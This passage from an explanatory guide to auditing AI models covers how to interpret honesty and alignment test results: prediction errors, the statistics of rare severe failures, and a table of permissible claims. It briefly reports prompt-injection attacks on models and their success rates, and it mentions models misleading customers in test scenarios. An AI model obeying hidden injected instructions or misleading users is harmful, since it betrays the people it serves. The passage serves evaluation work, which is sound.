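A prediction can succeed even if the auditor has misnamed the dimension, because social desirability could produce the same prediction errors as honesty. A failed prediction is also ambiguous when models hardly differ. If item averages already had an error of 0.32 in the example, latent scores would have almost nothing left to predict, even if every model were honest.

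The result also describes the comparison group as a whole. A model with unusual training could be an exception even if the dimension predicts the others well, so the auditor should calculate the prediction errors for the insurer's model before relying on the result.

### Rare failures and the case for averages

A model can have a good average score and still have rare, severe failures. If an assistant makes no serious errors in 1,000 representative conversations, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million conversations would include about 3,000 serious errors. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Anthropic says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of audit sessions, and considers this an inherent limit of behavioural tests. Strong evidence for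 an honesty dimension would not solve the problem, because an unusual trigger could cause a failure that has little to do with the model's ordinary honesty.

Averages can also hide where failures occur. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads while using a computer. Two of 2,800 attacks succeeded (0.07%), but they occurred in two different scenarios out of 14. Even a small failure rate matters when attacks are repeated. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in one of OpenAI's tests. If attempts were independent, a model with that rate would resist 100 in a row only 81% of the time. OpenAI therefore also reports, for a different kind of attack, how often the model withstands every attempt in a series.

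Averages are still useful for screening models and tracking versions. If a new version misleads customers in 4% of test scenarios and the old one did so in 1%, the insurer has good reason to investigate before switching, whether or not honesty is a dimension. The comparison requires the same scenarios, prompts and judge for both versions. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across its system cards because its tests and graders change over time.

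A claim that one model is more aligned than others should be limited to the test used to compare them. Anthropic, for example, called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date "on our automated behavioral audit". Without that qualification, readers could take the claim to apply to situations the audit did not cover.

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of evidence supports. The letters refer to the four prediction methods.

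| Evidence | Permissible claim |
|---|---|
| Answers repeat across runs, but only under one prompt | The model gives these answers to these items under this prompt. |
| Answers also hold across wordings, formats and option orders | The model has stable responses to these items. |
| (a) predicts almost as well as random variation allows | The tested models respond alike to these items. The results do not support a ranking. |
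| (b) beats (a), but neither (c) nor (d) beats (b) | The models use the scale differently. Each situation that matters needs its own test. |
| (d) clearly beats (c) | The model's results apply to situations close to the tested ones, which the auditor should list. |
| (c) clearly beats (b), including on new families of items | A shared dimension helps predict responses across these kinds of situation in models like these. Its name needs separate evidence. |
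| (c) also predicts human-checked behaviour in realistic conversations from the deployment | The scores help predict behaviour in this deployment, with a stated error, until the model or system prompt changes. |
| No severe failures in *n* representative conversations | The failure rate in such conversations is probably below 3/*n*. |
| A new version has a better average on the same scenarios with the same judge | The new version did better on this audit. |
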